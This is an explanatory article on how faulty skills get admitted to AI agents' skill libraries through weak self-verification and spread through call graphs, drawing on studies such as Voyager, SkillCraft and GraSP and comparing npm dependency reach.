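# How a faulty skill spreads through an AI agent's skill library, and what gets blamed when tasks fail

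## Agent skill libraries and how a faulty skill gets into one

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats this until the task seems done. Without long-term storage, the agent starts each task from nothing. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still works out the hundred-and-first from scratch. Developers have responded by letting agents save procedures that worked and reuse them.

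A *skill* is a stored procedure that an agent can call or follow in later tasks. It may be code, written instructions, or both. The agent keeps its skills in a *skill library* and retrieves the ones that seem to fit each new task. A *primitive skill* calls only basic tools, which are functions that the agent's developers supply, such as one that reads a file or queries a database. A *composite skill* calls at least one other skill. In the game Minecraft, for example, a skill for mining stone may call an older skill for making a wooden pickaxe.

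Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, points out that the same Python function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another, depending on who maintains it. It is a tool if someone outside the agent wrote and released it, and a skill if the agent proposed it, checked it and keeps revising it. A plan differs from both because the agent uses it once, and a memory differs because it records what happened, not how to do something.

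Agents can easily produce plausible procedures, so a library needs a gate to filter candidate skills before they are stored. Li calls this gate the admission boundary and argues that a library improves only if the gate filters well. One common gate is *self-verification*, in which the agent or its own model decides whether a skill worked, without an outside check. A *false-positive skill* is one that passes the gate even though it is wrong for some or all inputs.

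### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is the historical model for skill libraries that agents write themselves. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that is still a good illustration of how a skill gets stored, although the agent was built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

The loop starts when GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, position and surroundings, and lists of its completed and failed tasks, then proposes one new task, such as crafting a particular tool. The prompt rules out tasks that can't be checked from the player's status alone. Placing torches is excluded, for example, because confirming it would require looking at the screen, and the version of GPT-4 that Voyager used could read only text.

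To retrieve skills for the task, Voyager first has GPT-3.5 draft a general suggestion for solving it, then combines the suggestion with feedback from the game to form a search query. It turns the query into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning) and fetches the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, with those five skills and the basic tools in its prompt. Voyager instructs GPT-4 to write a generic function that checks whether the required items are in the inventory before using them, because later functions will call it.

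Voyager runs the function in the game and collects progress messages, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and any errors from the code interpreter. A separate GPT-4 call, the critic, then judges whether the task succeeded and gives advice if it failed. The critic receives the task, some background on it and the agent's state after the run, but not the code. For mining and smelting tasks, its instructions are to check only the inventory. One worked example in its prompt treats a piece of rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, but a piece left over from an earlier fight would pass the same check.

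If the critic's verdict is failure, GPT-4 uses the feedback to revise the function. If the task is still unsolved after four rounds in total, Voyager moves on to another one. If the verdict is success, Voyager stores the function at once. GPT-3.5 writes a description of no more than six sentences, and the library entry contains the program and an embedding of that description, which serves as the search key. The entry does not include the evidence for the critic's verdict.

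When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items, the largest drop from removing any of the three kinds of feedback. This is good evidence that an agent needs some signal for when to move on, but the test did not measure how many of the stored skills were correct. They acknowledge that the critic sometimes errs. In their example, it failed to accept spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. That kind of error keeps a good skill out of the library. The opposite error, accepting a failed attempt, adds a faulty skill, and the published algorithm has no step for retesting or removing skills.

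One of the sample skills printed in the appendix seems to be faulty in this way. The function craftWoodenPlanks searches the inventory for any of seven kinds of log and picks the matching kind of plank. If it finds no log, it calls another skill, mineWoodLog, to get one. It then uses the empty result of the original search, so the plank has no name and the crafting step cannot work. This fault is inferred from the printed code; Wang and colleagues do not report it. The function works if the inventory already contains a log, as it presumably did at the start of the run that got the skill into the library.

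### The four parts of a skill

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is when the skill applies, π is what it does, T is when it stops, and R is its inputs and outputs.

- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent currently observes and the agent's goal, and gives 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 if it is not.
- π is the policy, the working part of the skill. It takes the current observation and the history so far and gives the next step, which is either a basic action or a call to another skill in the library.
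- T is the termination condition. It determines when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R is the interface: the skill's name, its parameters and the type of result it returns.

A skill is primitive if its policy π selects only basic actions, and composite if π sometimes selects another skill. Jiang and colleagues also explain why a skill needs each of its parts. Without C, the skill cannot select itself for a situation. Without T, a caller cannot tell when to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without π, the skill is only a label.

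This description helps specify what is wrong with a skill. The fault in craftWoodenPlanks could be in π, which lacks a line that searches the inventory again after mining. It could equally be in C, which lets the skill run when the agent has no log, a case the code cannot handle. Narrowing C would make the skill correct, but every skill that calls it would then have to ensure that the agent has a log first.

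None of the four parts records how anyone checked the skill. Li considers this four-part description adequate for a library that never changes. For one that changes, Li adds fields for how the skill may be edited, what check can admit it to the library, and which earlier version it replaces.

### Skills written as instructions and skills written as code

A code skill is a program that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so ordinary software testing applies to it. The inputs include the state of the world, such as the contents of the inventory in the craftWoodenPlanks example. Jiang and colleagues note that code skills need a safe place to run and tend to break when the interfaces they rely on change. An instruction skill is text that the model reads and follows. People can write and review it easily, but the model may interpret it differently from one run to the next, and the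 only way to test it is to watch how tasks turn out. Many current systems combine the two in a package, a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md and optional scripts. If the instructions and the code disagree, the agent has to choose between them.

The variation between runs can be large. In *VISE*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) froze a set of packaged skills and ran each task three times with GPT-5.5. With baseline skills from Skill-Creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, the average success rate was 39.5%. 54.1% of tasks succeeded at least once, but only 24.6% succeeded all three times. So about 38% of the successful runs were on tasks that also failed at least once. Some of those failures may have come from the model failing to follow a sound skill correctly, so the figure is not a rate of faulty skills. But it does mean that a single success with an instruction skill is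 weaker evidence than a single success with code.

### How one lucky success admits a false-positive skill

Voyager adds a skill to its library after a single verdict of success from the critic. A faulty skill can earn that verdict if the run happens to use an input the skill handles, as probably happened with craftWoodenPlanks. The critic is then right that the run succeeded, but Voyager stores the skill as if the verdict showed that the skill itself was correct.

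A run can also succeed by a route other than the one the skill describes. *Mars* (2024) gives an example from a version of the game Crafter with altered rules, where mining grass yields wood. The plan was to mine a tree and then place a table. The model controlling the character mined grass by accident, got wood and completed the task, so the library saved the plan about the tree. The researchers inferred this from the stored plans, which matched the game's normal rules and not the altered ones. Because the library stored only successful sequences, the agent kept reusing the wrong plan, which made its exploration much less efficient.

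The check itself can also be wrong. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks through a command line. They replayed each run up to the first complete solution, graded that solution with the benchmark's official evaluator, and compared the grade with the agent's own verdict. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. About 90% of correct solutions passed the agents' checks, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct, because wrong first solutions were common and the checks missed many of them. These were solutions to hard benchmark tasks, not stored skills, so the proportion in a real library could be higher or lower.

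*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to skill admission. Its system writes skills without seeing the answers to the tasks, and a separate model session writes tests for them from public documentation. Of 84 tasks, 58 passed the system's own tests, but 25 of those 58 scored zero on the benchmark's hidden tests, so 43% of the passes were false. Tasks that passed the system's tests were still somewhat more likely to succeed on the hidden tests (57%, against 49% of all tasks). The false passes occurred even though a model judged, on a sample of 15 tasks, that the system's tests covered 89% of what the hidden tests were meant to check.

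The average harm from this is less clear. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, in which skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, while curated skills raised it by 16.2. Using the same benchmark, Yan and colleagues found that self-written skills lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by 1.6 points but raised GPT 5.2's by 7.2. These averages combine useful and harmful skills, so there could be many false positives even when the overall gain or loss is small.

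Some systems now keep the agent's claim of success separate from the check on it. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, which stores the outcome that the agent software reports in one place and any verification in another, and records whether the verification came from the agent, a tool, a person or an external test suite. An agent can submit only verification marked as self-reported, and if two verification records conflict, Zep does not automatically admit skills from that run. The designers say this does not make the verdicts true, but it lets someone looking after the library see which skills are supported only by the agent's own report.

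### An invented library with one fault

The following example is an invented library of five skills for an agent that writes reports from a database.

| Skill | Kind | Calls | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_record | primitive | basic tools only | faulty: returns an empty field for 4% of records |
| summarise_record | composite | get_record | no mistake of its own |
| build_report | composite | summarise_record, for 20 records | no mistake of its own |
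| get_price | primitive | basic tools only | sound |
| write_table | primitive | basic tools only | sound |

The faulty get_record skill returns nothing for the field even though the database holds a value for it, and the code raises no error.

Suppose the library works as Voyager's does, and the agent writes get_record during a task that needs one record. If that record is a random one, there is a 96% chance that it comes back complete. The critic then correctly reports that the task succeeded, and the faulty skill enters the library as a false positive. Later the agent writes summarise_record, which calls get_record and briefly summarises the result, and tries it on one record. If this is a new random record, the chance that neither trial triggered the fault is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. If the agent reuses the first record, the second trial adds no information about get_record, and the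 chance stays at 96%.

Even drawing a record with an empty field might not stop the fault. summarise_record still produces a summary with one fact missing, and a critic that receives the summary without the original record has little reason to reject it. A fault that runs but leaves no visible sign in the final result is called a *masked fault*.

The agent then writes build_report, which needs 20 summaries and so is far more likely to hit an empty field than either earlier trial was. The fault is two calls further down, in a skill the library has listed as working since its first run, but someone who notices a gap in the report may suspect build_report because it is the newest code.

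## Working out which skills a faulty primitive reaches

Someone who learns that get_record sometimes returns an empty field can find the other skills this could affect by drawing a *call graph*. Each skill is a point, with an arrow to each skill it calls. In the invented library, arrows run from build_report to summarise_record and from summarise_record to get_record. The skills get_price and write_table have no arrows.

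The *dependents* of a skill are all the skills that call it, directly or through other skills. To read them off the graph, follow the arrows backwards:

1. Start a list with the faulty skill on it.
2. Add every skill that calls anything on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new, then cross out the faulty skill.

For get_record, this adds summarise_record, then build_report, and then nothing, so get_record has two dependents. The procedure finishes even if two skills call each other, because it never adds a skill twice.

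### Finding the calls

For code skills, a script can draw most of the graph by searching each skill's code for the names of the others. Recording the calls made during real runs misses calls whose conditions don't arise in those runs. Voyager's craftWoodenPlanks, for example, calls mineWoodLog only if the inventory has no wood, so a recording of a run that started with wood would not show the link between the two skills.

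Instruction skills are harder to trace. Their text may name another skill, or it may only describe a step, such as fetching a customer's record, and leave the model to pick a skill for it. A search for skill names misses the second kind of link, which only recorded runs reveal. A library that contains both kinds of skill therefore needs both the search and the recorded runs.

Conditional calls are common in libraries built around prerequisites. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a Minecraft agent 40 primitive skills and 183 composite ones. The composite skills check their prerequisites and run whatever skill supplies a missing one. For example, mineDiamond runs craftIronPickaxe if the agent has no iron pickaxe. Crafting the pickaxe requires iron and sticks, so a fault in a basic crafting skill can reach mineDiamond through several levels of calls, but only on runs that start without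 the pickaxe.

Odyssey has 40 primitive skills and 183 composite skills. Every composite uses at least one primitive, so a fault in a primitive can reach, on average, at least 183 / 40, or about 4.6, composites. The real average is surely higher, because a skill such as mineDiamond needs both mining and crafting. The general mining and crafting primitives probably have far more dependents than average, since many composites mine or craft a particular item.

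A call graph also helps you interpret test results, because following the arrows forwards from a task shows which skills the test could have used. Liu and colleagues ran five basic tasks 120 times each, from making a crafting table to obtaining a diamond, and every run succeeded within 15 minutes. These results are good evidence that the skills behind those tasks work, although 120 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. The runs provide no evidence about the skills for breeding animals, which those tasks don't need.

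Some systems store the graph along with the skills. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes one in which each skill is a program and the links between skills form a directed graph that grows and reorganises as the agent learns. A third-party review of the Voyager code that Wang and colleagues published found no record of how skills relate to each other, so anyone maintaining a Voyager library has to rebuild the graph from the code.

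It is hard to say how many systems check their graphs. Li lists the kind of check available in 35 representative systems, and only the entry for SkillOps includes a graph audit. But the list leaves out Programmatic Skill Networks, and a system could store a graph without auditing it.

### When a bad value travels without a call

A skill can also use another skill's output without calling that skill. Suppose the agent runs build_report and then passes the report to write_table, which saves it as a table. The write_table skill doesn't call get_record, so it isn't a dependent, and its code is sound, but the saved table has the same gaps as the report.

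A skill can also call get_record without being affected by the fault. A skill that calls it only to confirm that a record exists would be a dependent, but an empty field would not affect it. So the list of dependents can be too long or too short, depending on what the skills do with the data.

| Skill | Calls get_record? | Can its output contain the gaps? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| summarise_record | yes, directly | yes | retest it and redo saved summaries |
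| build_report | yes, through summarise_record | yes | retest it and redo saved reports |
| write_table | no | yes, if the agent passes it a summary or report | leave the code alone and redo saved tables |
| get_price | no | no | nothing |

Repairing get_record corrects later calls, but not the summaries, reports and tables the agent has already saved. The agent can find the affected ones only if it recorded which skills and inputs produced each saved output. Without these records, the safe option is to redo everything that might have come from get_record.

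The same distinction applies in Minecraft, where the inventory carries over between runs. If craftIronPickaxe ran yesterday, mineDiamond can use that pickaxe today without calling the skill that made it.

### Calling a skill by name or copying its code

When an agent builds a new skill out of an old one, it can either call the old skill by name or copy its code. A call by name runs whatever version the library currently holds. If summarise_record and build_report call get_record by name, any repair or bad change to get_record reaches them on their next run, without edits to either skill.

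Copying breaks this connection. Suppose the agent had pasted the code of get_record into summarise_record. Repairing get_record would leave the fault in summarise_record, and the call graph would have no arrow linking the two. Someone would have to search the library for the faulty lines, which is harder if the model renamed variables or rearranged the code when copying it. A copy does protect the new skill from later mistakes in the original. Version pinning, where the caller names one fixed version of a skill, gives the same protection and keeps the link visible.

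Voyager allows both, because GPT-4 sees the code of the retrieved skills and can either call them or copy their lines. According to a review of the code Wang and colleagues published, last checked in June 2026, Voyager makes all learned skills available when a function runs, not only the five in the prompt. A new skill can therefore call an old one that calls a still older one, and GPT-4 may build on a skill without seeing the code of the skills it depends on, including any fault in that code.

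According to the same review, when Voyager saves a skill under a name that already exists, the new code replaces the old code in the live library, and the new search entry replaces the old one. Voyager keeps the earlier version only as a separate file on disk. The change therefore takes effect at once for every skill that calls the replaced skill by name.

Voyager could spread a repair this way, but it could also lose a good skill. Suppose the library's mineWoodLog works for every kind of tree, and GPT-4, working in a birch forest, writes a new function with the same name that looks only for birch. After the new function succeeds once, every skill that calls mineWoodLog would use it without being retested. Someone could restore the old file by hand, but they would first have to notice that those skills had stopped working outside birch forests.

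People also copy whole libraries, which causes the same trouble on a larger scale. In *How to sync your Claude skills across Cowork and Code*, the newsletter author thedatawriter describes having 48 skills spread across Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a separate store, and assuming that the three sets matched. A skill updated in Claude Code two days earlier gave wrong output in Cowork, which still had an older copy. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates why a list of dependents should cover every copy of the library.

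### How often the fault spoils a result

The call graph shows which skills a fault can reach, but not how often the fault will spoil their results. That depends on how failures relate to one another.

The simplest assumption is that calls fail independently. If each call succeeds with probability p, then n calls all succeed with probability pⁿ. Suppose a composite skill calls three skills, each of which calls three more, each of which calls three primitives, for a total of 27 primitive calls. If each call works 99% of the time, all 27 work about 76% of the time. For the whole skill to work 95% of the time, each call would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

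This calculation assumes that a single failed call spoils the result, that nothing retries a failed call, and that the composite skills add no mistakes of their own. Under these assumptions, only the number of calls matters, so a flat skill that made 27 calls in a row would have the same 76% chance.

The fault in get_record is different because it affects the same 4% of records every time. If a report covers 20 records chosen at random from a large database, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The formula has the same form as before, but the randomness comes from the choice of records, not from the skill.

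Retrying get_record after a failure doesn't help, because a second call on the same record returns the same empty field. If get_record instead failed at random on 4% of calls, one retry after each failure would cut the failure rate to 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%.

How the affected records are spread across the reports also matters. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 reports on 20 records each, and 800 of the 20,000 records are affected.

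| Where the 800 affected records fall | Reports with at least one gap | Average gaps in each of those reports |
|---|---|---|
| scattered at random | about 560 | 1.4 |
| all in the same 40 reports | 40 | 20 |

The second row could happen if the fault affected only records from one old data source and each report covered a single source. In both rows, get_record is faulty for 4% of records, so you can't tell from that figure alone whether more than half of the reports will have a small gap or 40 reports will have nothing in the field.

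Sharing a primitive also makes separate tasks fail together. Suppose a newly written primitive has a 4% chance of a fault bad enough to break every skill that calls it. Compare ten composite skills that each have their own primitive with ten that all share one. The expected number of broken composites is 0.4 in both cases. With separate primitives, there is a 34% chance that at least one composite breaks and practically no chance that all ten do. With a shared primitive, there is a 4% chance that all ten break, and otherwise none do.

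Treating the ten skills as independent would therefore give the right average but miss the possibility that they all break at once. For a single composite skill, the same assumption can be too pessimistic. Suppose each of the 27 calls in the earlier example works 99% of the time. If we don't know how their failures are related, the chance that all 27 work could be anywhere from 73% to 99%. It is 73% if no two calls ever fail in the same run, because the 27 risks of 1% add up. It is 99% if the calls always fail together, as they would if they all used the same primitive on the same input.

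### What software packages show about reach

Software packages are a much larger example of code built on other code. JavaScript developers share packages through npm, which installs a package along with everything it depends on. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built the dependency graph of all 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. They define a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly, like the dependents of a skill.

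Reach was very uneven. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, so a fault in any one of them could have reached 20% to 25% of npm. Only about 24,500 packages, fewer than 4%, reached ten or more others, so a fault in a typical package would have reached fewer than ten.

The averages are less reliable. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the average package reached about 230 others and depended on about 80. By their definitions these averages should be equal, because every pair of a package and its dependent counts once in each total, so at least one of them must have been counted differently. An average is also a poor guide to the worst case. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that two graphs of six packages can have the same average reach even though the most influential package reaches five others in one and only three in the other.

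Even a small, simple package can have great reach. When left-pad, a utility package, was removed in March 2016, a large percentage of npm packages became unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies per package rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, but by 2018 the average package depended on about 80 others, including indirect dependencies.

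The count also depends on which links are in the graph. In July 2018, an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of eslint-scope, a component of a tool that developers use to check their code, and released a malicious version. The ordinary measure of reach leaves out tools used only during development. When Zimmermann and colleagues added direct links to such tools, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages. A skill library's graph has a similar gap if the agent uses one skill to write others. A fault in the writing skill could affect every skill it writes, even though none of them call it.

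These figures are better evidence for the uneven pattern than for its size today or its depth. They stop in April 2018, and npm has changed since then. The measure of reach also counts a direct dependent the same as one five links away, so it doesn't show how deep a fault travels.

That pattern probably carries over to skill libraries, because an agent that can retrieve a general-purpose skill has reason to build many others on it. Odyssey's mining and crafting primitives are an example. But there are several reasons not to carry over the numbers:

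- npm packages list their dependencies in a configuration file. In a skill library, the links may exist only in code or in the model's choices during a run.
- Zimmermann and colleagues were studying security. A malicious package can do harm as soon as someone installs it, because npm runs installation scripts with the user's permissions. A skill that returns a wrong value does harm only if something calls it on an input that triggers the fault, so the number of dependents overstates how many skills will actually give wrong results.
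- npm developers can lock their dependencies to particular versions. This keeps a package working the same way everywhere, but it also means that a fix doesn't arrive until someone updates the lock file. In Voyager, a change reaches every skill that calls by name at once.
- Nearly 200,000 people maintained the packages on npm. A single model may write a whole skill library, so it could make the same mistake in several skills that never call each other. The call graph would not connect them.

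The comparison is most useful for deciding which skills to check first. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that vetting the 1,500 npm packages with the most dependents, about 0.2% of the total, would make the average number of unvetted packages a user has to trust ten times smaller. The estimate assumes that vetting catches every problem, and each new release would need vetting again. They calculate that checking the changes in one new release of each of the top 400 packages would mean reading more than 100,000 lines of code. A skill library is far smaller, so its owner could count the dependents of every skill and start with the one that has the most. In the invented library, that skill is get_record.

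## Choosing how deeply skills should call one another

In the invented library, build_report calls summarise_record, which calls get_record. If the skills never called each other, the agent would run get_record itself, read the result, and pass it to a separate summarising skill. Both designs make the same database calls, but in the layered design the model doesn't read the records before other code uses them.

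*Depth* measures this layering. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), which describes a skill library for agents that use websites, a primitive skill has depth 1, and a composite skill is one level deeper than the deepest skill it calls. For example, get_record has depth 1, summarise_record depth 2 and build_report depth 3. *SCAFFOLD* sets no maximum depth, but it forbids circular calls and limits each skill to 30 lines. It argues that real procedures are naturally nested. A skill for booking a flight can call separate skills for searching dates, filling in passenger details and confirming payment, and a fixed number of levels would force the agent to flatten such procedures.

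### Flat and nested skills in SkillCraft

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs directly on its own benchmark of 126 tasks in 21 families. In most tasks, the agent gathers facts about several items from web services and saves the results in a file. An easy task might cover three cat breeds with three tool calls each, nine in total, while a hard task covers five items and takes 25 calls. A task succeeds if its result earns at least 90% of the available points.

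Chen and colleagues ran the tasks in three modes:

- With no library, the agent calls basic tools one at a time.
- With flat skills, the agent can save a piece of code and rerun it on other inputs, but the code can call only basic tools.
- With nested skills, saved code can also call other saved skills, up to ten levels deep.

Flat skills helped all eight models tested complete more tasks, with gains of between one and 17 tasks. Chen and colleagues tried nesting on three of the models. The table shows two of them and the average number of tokens each used per task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost.

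| Model | Measure | No library | Flat skills | Nested skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | success | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | tokens | 1.23M | 0.26M | 0.60M |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | success | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | tokens | 1.36M | 0.40M | 0.63M |

GPT-5.2 had about 14 fewer successes with nested skills than with flat ones, and scored lower than it did with no library. Claude's success rate was the same with nested and flat skills, but it used over 50% more tokens with nested ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 also used more tokens with nested skills (0.68M against 0.53M). Nested skills still used far fewer tokens than having no library, but the token averages include only tasks the agent solved.

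The 11-point drop from flat to nested skills is larger than chance would usually produce in 126 independent tasks. The 8-point gap between nested skills and no library could more easily be luck. The tasks also aren't fully independent, because each family contains six versions of the same job, and a model that handles one badly may handle the others badly too. The results are therefore good evidence that nesting didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that nested skills are worse than none.

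### How one empty field stopped a whole task

Chen and colleagues trace one typical failure, in a task that asks for encyclopedia entries on several dog breeds:

1. The skill get_breed_profile fetches a breed's name, temperament, life span and weight. For some rare breeds, a field such as temperament comes back empty.
2. The skill analyze_breed_complete calls get_breed_profile and splits the temperament text at its commas. If there is no text to split, Python raises an error.
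3. The skill compile_breed_encyclopedia calls analyze_breed_complete for each breed in turn. The error stops it, and the encyclopedia is never finished.

A small gap in the data can lead to a much larger loss. A typical SkillCraft task gives 30 points for complete data and 50 for accurate fields. If those points fall in proportion to what is missing, one empty field out of 25 deducts about 3 points and the task still passes. One missing entry out of five deducts 16 points, which is enough to fail the task, and a crash can lose every entry.

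A skill receives the same empty field whether the source has no value or another skill failed to return it, so it isn't obvious which skill to repair. If the web service has no temperament on file for a rare breed, get_breed_profile is returning the data correctly, and analyze_breed_complete should have allowed for an empty field. In the invented library, the database does hold the missing value, so the fault is in get_record.

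Nested skills often ran without error 95% to 99% of the time, so crashes like this one were a small share of runs. Perhaps a few crashes in top-level skills caused most of the task failures, or perhaps many skills ran normally and returned wrong or incomplete results, which leave no error message. The published figures don't show which happened. They also don't show whether nested skills crashed less often than flat ones, because the figures for flat skills are inconsistent. Claude's flat skills ran without error 81% of the time in one table, but 98% to 100% at every difficulty level in another.

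### Why the verifier accepted the skill

SkillCraft has a verifier that is meant to keep bad skills out of the library. It works in three stages:

- When the agent tries to save a skill, the verifier parses the code and rejects it if the syntax is invalid.
- When a skill crashes, the verifier returns the error message, the inputs and the place where the error occurred, so that the agent can debug it.
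- After a skill runs, the verifier inspects its output. If more than half of the fields contain "Unknown", "None" or 0, it rejects the skill as low quality.

The get_breed_profile skill passes all three checks. Its code is valid, it doesn't crash, and a profile that lacks only a temperament has one empty field out of four. Even two empty fields would pass, since a profile fails only when more than half are empty. A first test on a common breed could look perfect. The error appears only when analyze_breed_complete runs, and the report points to a line in that skill's code.

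A lower limit would catch more gaps, but it would also reject correct results, such as a count of 0 for a software project with no open issues. The main problem is that the verifier counts fields without information about which ones other skills need. For example, a missing temperament is harmless to a skill that uses only the weight.

The verifier does detect larger gaps. In another trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 saved a skill called process_cat_breed and ran it on three breeds. Each run produced a warning that two groups of fields were missing. The agent read the warnings, made eight extra calls to repair the results, and passed the task. It used 1.5 million tokens, while Claude used about half as many tokens to complete the same task with ordinary tool calls.

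This trace suggests why flat skills might be more forgiving. When a flat skill finishes, the model reads the output and can fill in what is missing. When one skill calls another, the calling code receives the output directly and handles only the problems its author anticipated. Another of Chen and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. On 48 tasks, they had agents write single-use scripts with all values typed in, which left the model little chance to step in. GPT-5.2's success rate was 94% when it called tools one at a time and 85% with the scripts. Claude's fell less, from 98% to 96%.

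On the same 48 tasks, flat skills lowered Claude's success rate from 98% to 90% and GPT-5.2's from 94% to 90%, although they helped both models on the full set. For strong models, the main benefit of flat skills is lower cost, and their effect on success is small enough that they can help on one set of tasks and hurt on another.

### What caused the drop

Chen and colleagues propose three causes:

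- *Compounding failures*: a skill depends on everything below it, so more levels mean more chances to fail.
- *Latent bugs*: a skill written early may have a mistake that appears only when another skill uses it on an unusual input.
- *Debugging cost*: tracing a failure through several levels can take more work than redoing the task with basic tools.

All three explanations are plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure them separately. The dog-breed trace shows a latent bug, and they don't count how many other failures were of that kind. Compounding can't be the whole explanation, because a flat skill that makes as many calls carries the same risk.

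The study also planted no fault. To measure how nesting spreads a fault, an experimenter would put a known mistake in one primitive skill and give the same tasks to agents with flat and nested libraries, then repeat the runs without the mistake. The runs without the mistake would show the effect of nesting itself, and the extra failures in the runs with the mistake would show the effect of the fault spreading. GPT-5.2's drop in SkillCraft combines the two effects, and may also reflect agents writing worse code when they have to design several layers.

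The results also don't show which depth is best. Ten levels was the maximum allowed rather than the typical depth, and the traced failure needed only three. SkillCraft tested nesting on DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, and Chen and colleagues' project page lists results only for agents with no library or with flat skills. Stronger models might write nested skills that handle empty fields better, but SkillCraft provides no evidence either way.

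### GraSP: a new graph for each task

*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a system that organises skills in a graph. This is compatible with SkillCraft's results because GraSP doesn't store skills that call other skills. For each task, it retrieves about five skills and has a model arrange them in a temporary plan. An arrow in the plan means that one step has to come before another because the later step needs either the earlier step's output or a change that the earlier step makes in the world.

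In one example, GraSP has to heat a potato and put it on a countertop in a text-based household simulator. The plan has four steps: find the potato, pick it up, heat it and put it down. GraSP checks before each step whether its conditions hold, and afterwards whether it worked. Heating fails because the microwave is closed. GraSP adds a step to open the microwave, then retries the heating and finishes the task without changing the steps that had already succeeded.

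GraSP can repair a plan in five ways. It can insert a missing step, change a step's inputs, swap in a different skill, reconnect nearby steps, or skip a step whose goal is already met. Each repair can add or change at most three steps. If two repairs of the same step fail, GraSP rebuilds the plan once. If that fails too, it falls back on ReAct, a plain agent loop with no plan.

Xia and colleagues tested GraSP with eight models on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and Bash commands. It beat every alternative in all 48 combinations of model and test set, and on average scored 6.9 points higher than the best one, which was usually ReAct with the same skills and no plan. The gains were much smaller on Bash commands, the test most like writing code, at less than one point for at least six of the eight models.

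With DeepSeek-V3.2, GraSP scored 80.6 on household tasks. Its score fell to 76.8 when it ran the skills as a simple sequence instead of a graph, and to 78.6 without local repair. ReAct scored 66.4 without skills and 74.9 with them. Much of GraSP's gain over ReAct without skills therefore came from having useful skills at all.

GraSP's tests don't show how it would cope with a skill that returns a wrong value. Xia and colleagues report that lower-quality skills reduced GraSP's score by about 5%, compared with about 9% for ReAct with skills. But by their description, they lowered the library's quality by removing a quarter or half of the skills, and a missing skill is easy to notice, unlike an empty field.

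The checks have a similar weakness. After each step, a model reads the recent observations and decides whether the step's stated condition is satisfied, not satisfied or uncertain. This is close to self-verification, with the advantage of checking every step. If the condition for get_record is only that a record came back, a record with an empty field satisfies it.

### Whether the two results conflict

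The results of SkillCraft and GraSP can both be true because the papers tested different things. In SkillCraft, the agent stores code that calls other stored code, and the values passed between levels don't have to be checked. In GraSP, the skills stay separate in the library, and the system checks each step before starting the next. SkillCraft compared its nested skills with skills that couldn't call each other, while GraSP compared its setup with a flat arrangement of the same skills. Neither paper tested nested stored skills with a check between the levels.

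On the dog-breed task, GraSP would probably limit the damage. It can't represent a loop, so its plan would need separate steps for each breed. If the analysis of one breed failed, the other breeds' entries would still be complete, and GraSP could try to repair the failed branch. This is only a prediction. The two studies used different tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model in both SkillCraft's nesting tests and Xia and colleagues' GraSP tests.

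A library can also be called "hierarchical" because of how its skills are filed. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), a model grouped skills under headings that an agent followed to find the one it needed. Performance improved, particularly when a skill could appear under more than one heading. The headings help the agent choose a skill but aren't part of it, so they can't pass along an empty field. A large library can have many levels of headings and still be flat in SkillCraft's sense.

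### When agents build on their own code

Experiments with coding agents cover many more rounds of reuse than SkillCraft does. They show what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own earlier code, though they don't use skill libraries.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), previously called EvoClaw, describes a design that isolates this effect well. Agents make a series of changes to a software project, either continuing from their own earlier work or starting each change from a clean copy in which all the earlier changes are correct. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), success fell from over 80% to at most 38% in a test of 12 models when agents had to keep developing the same code.

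*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 13 coding agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. Opus 4.6 solved 78.9% of rounds when each began from a correct reference version, but scored 44.0% when it continued from its own code. For most agents the gap was 22 to 40 percentage points.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. When an agent continues from its own code, its first failed round ends the attempt and every later round scores zero. Even an agent that never left a fault behind and solved each round 80% of the time would get through five rounds in a row only 33% of the time. Agents had four attempts, which offsets some of this, but the gap still doesn't directly measure how much harm earlier mistakes do.

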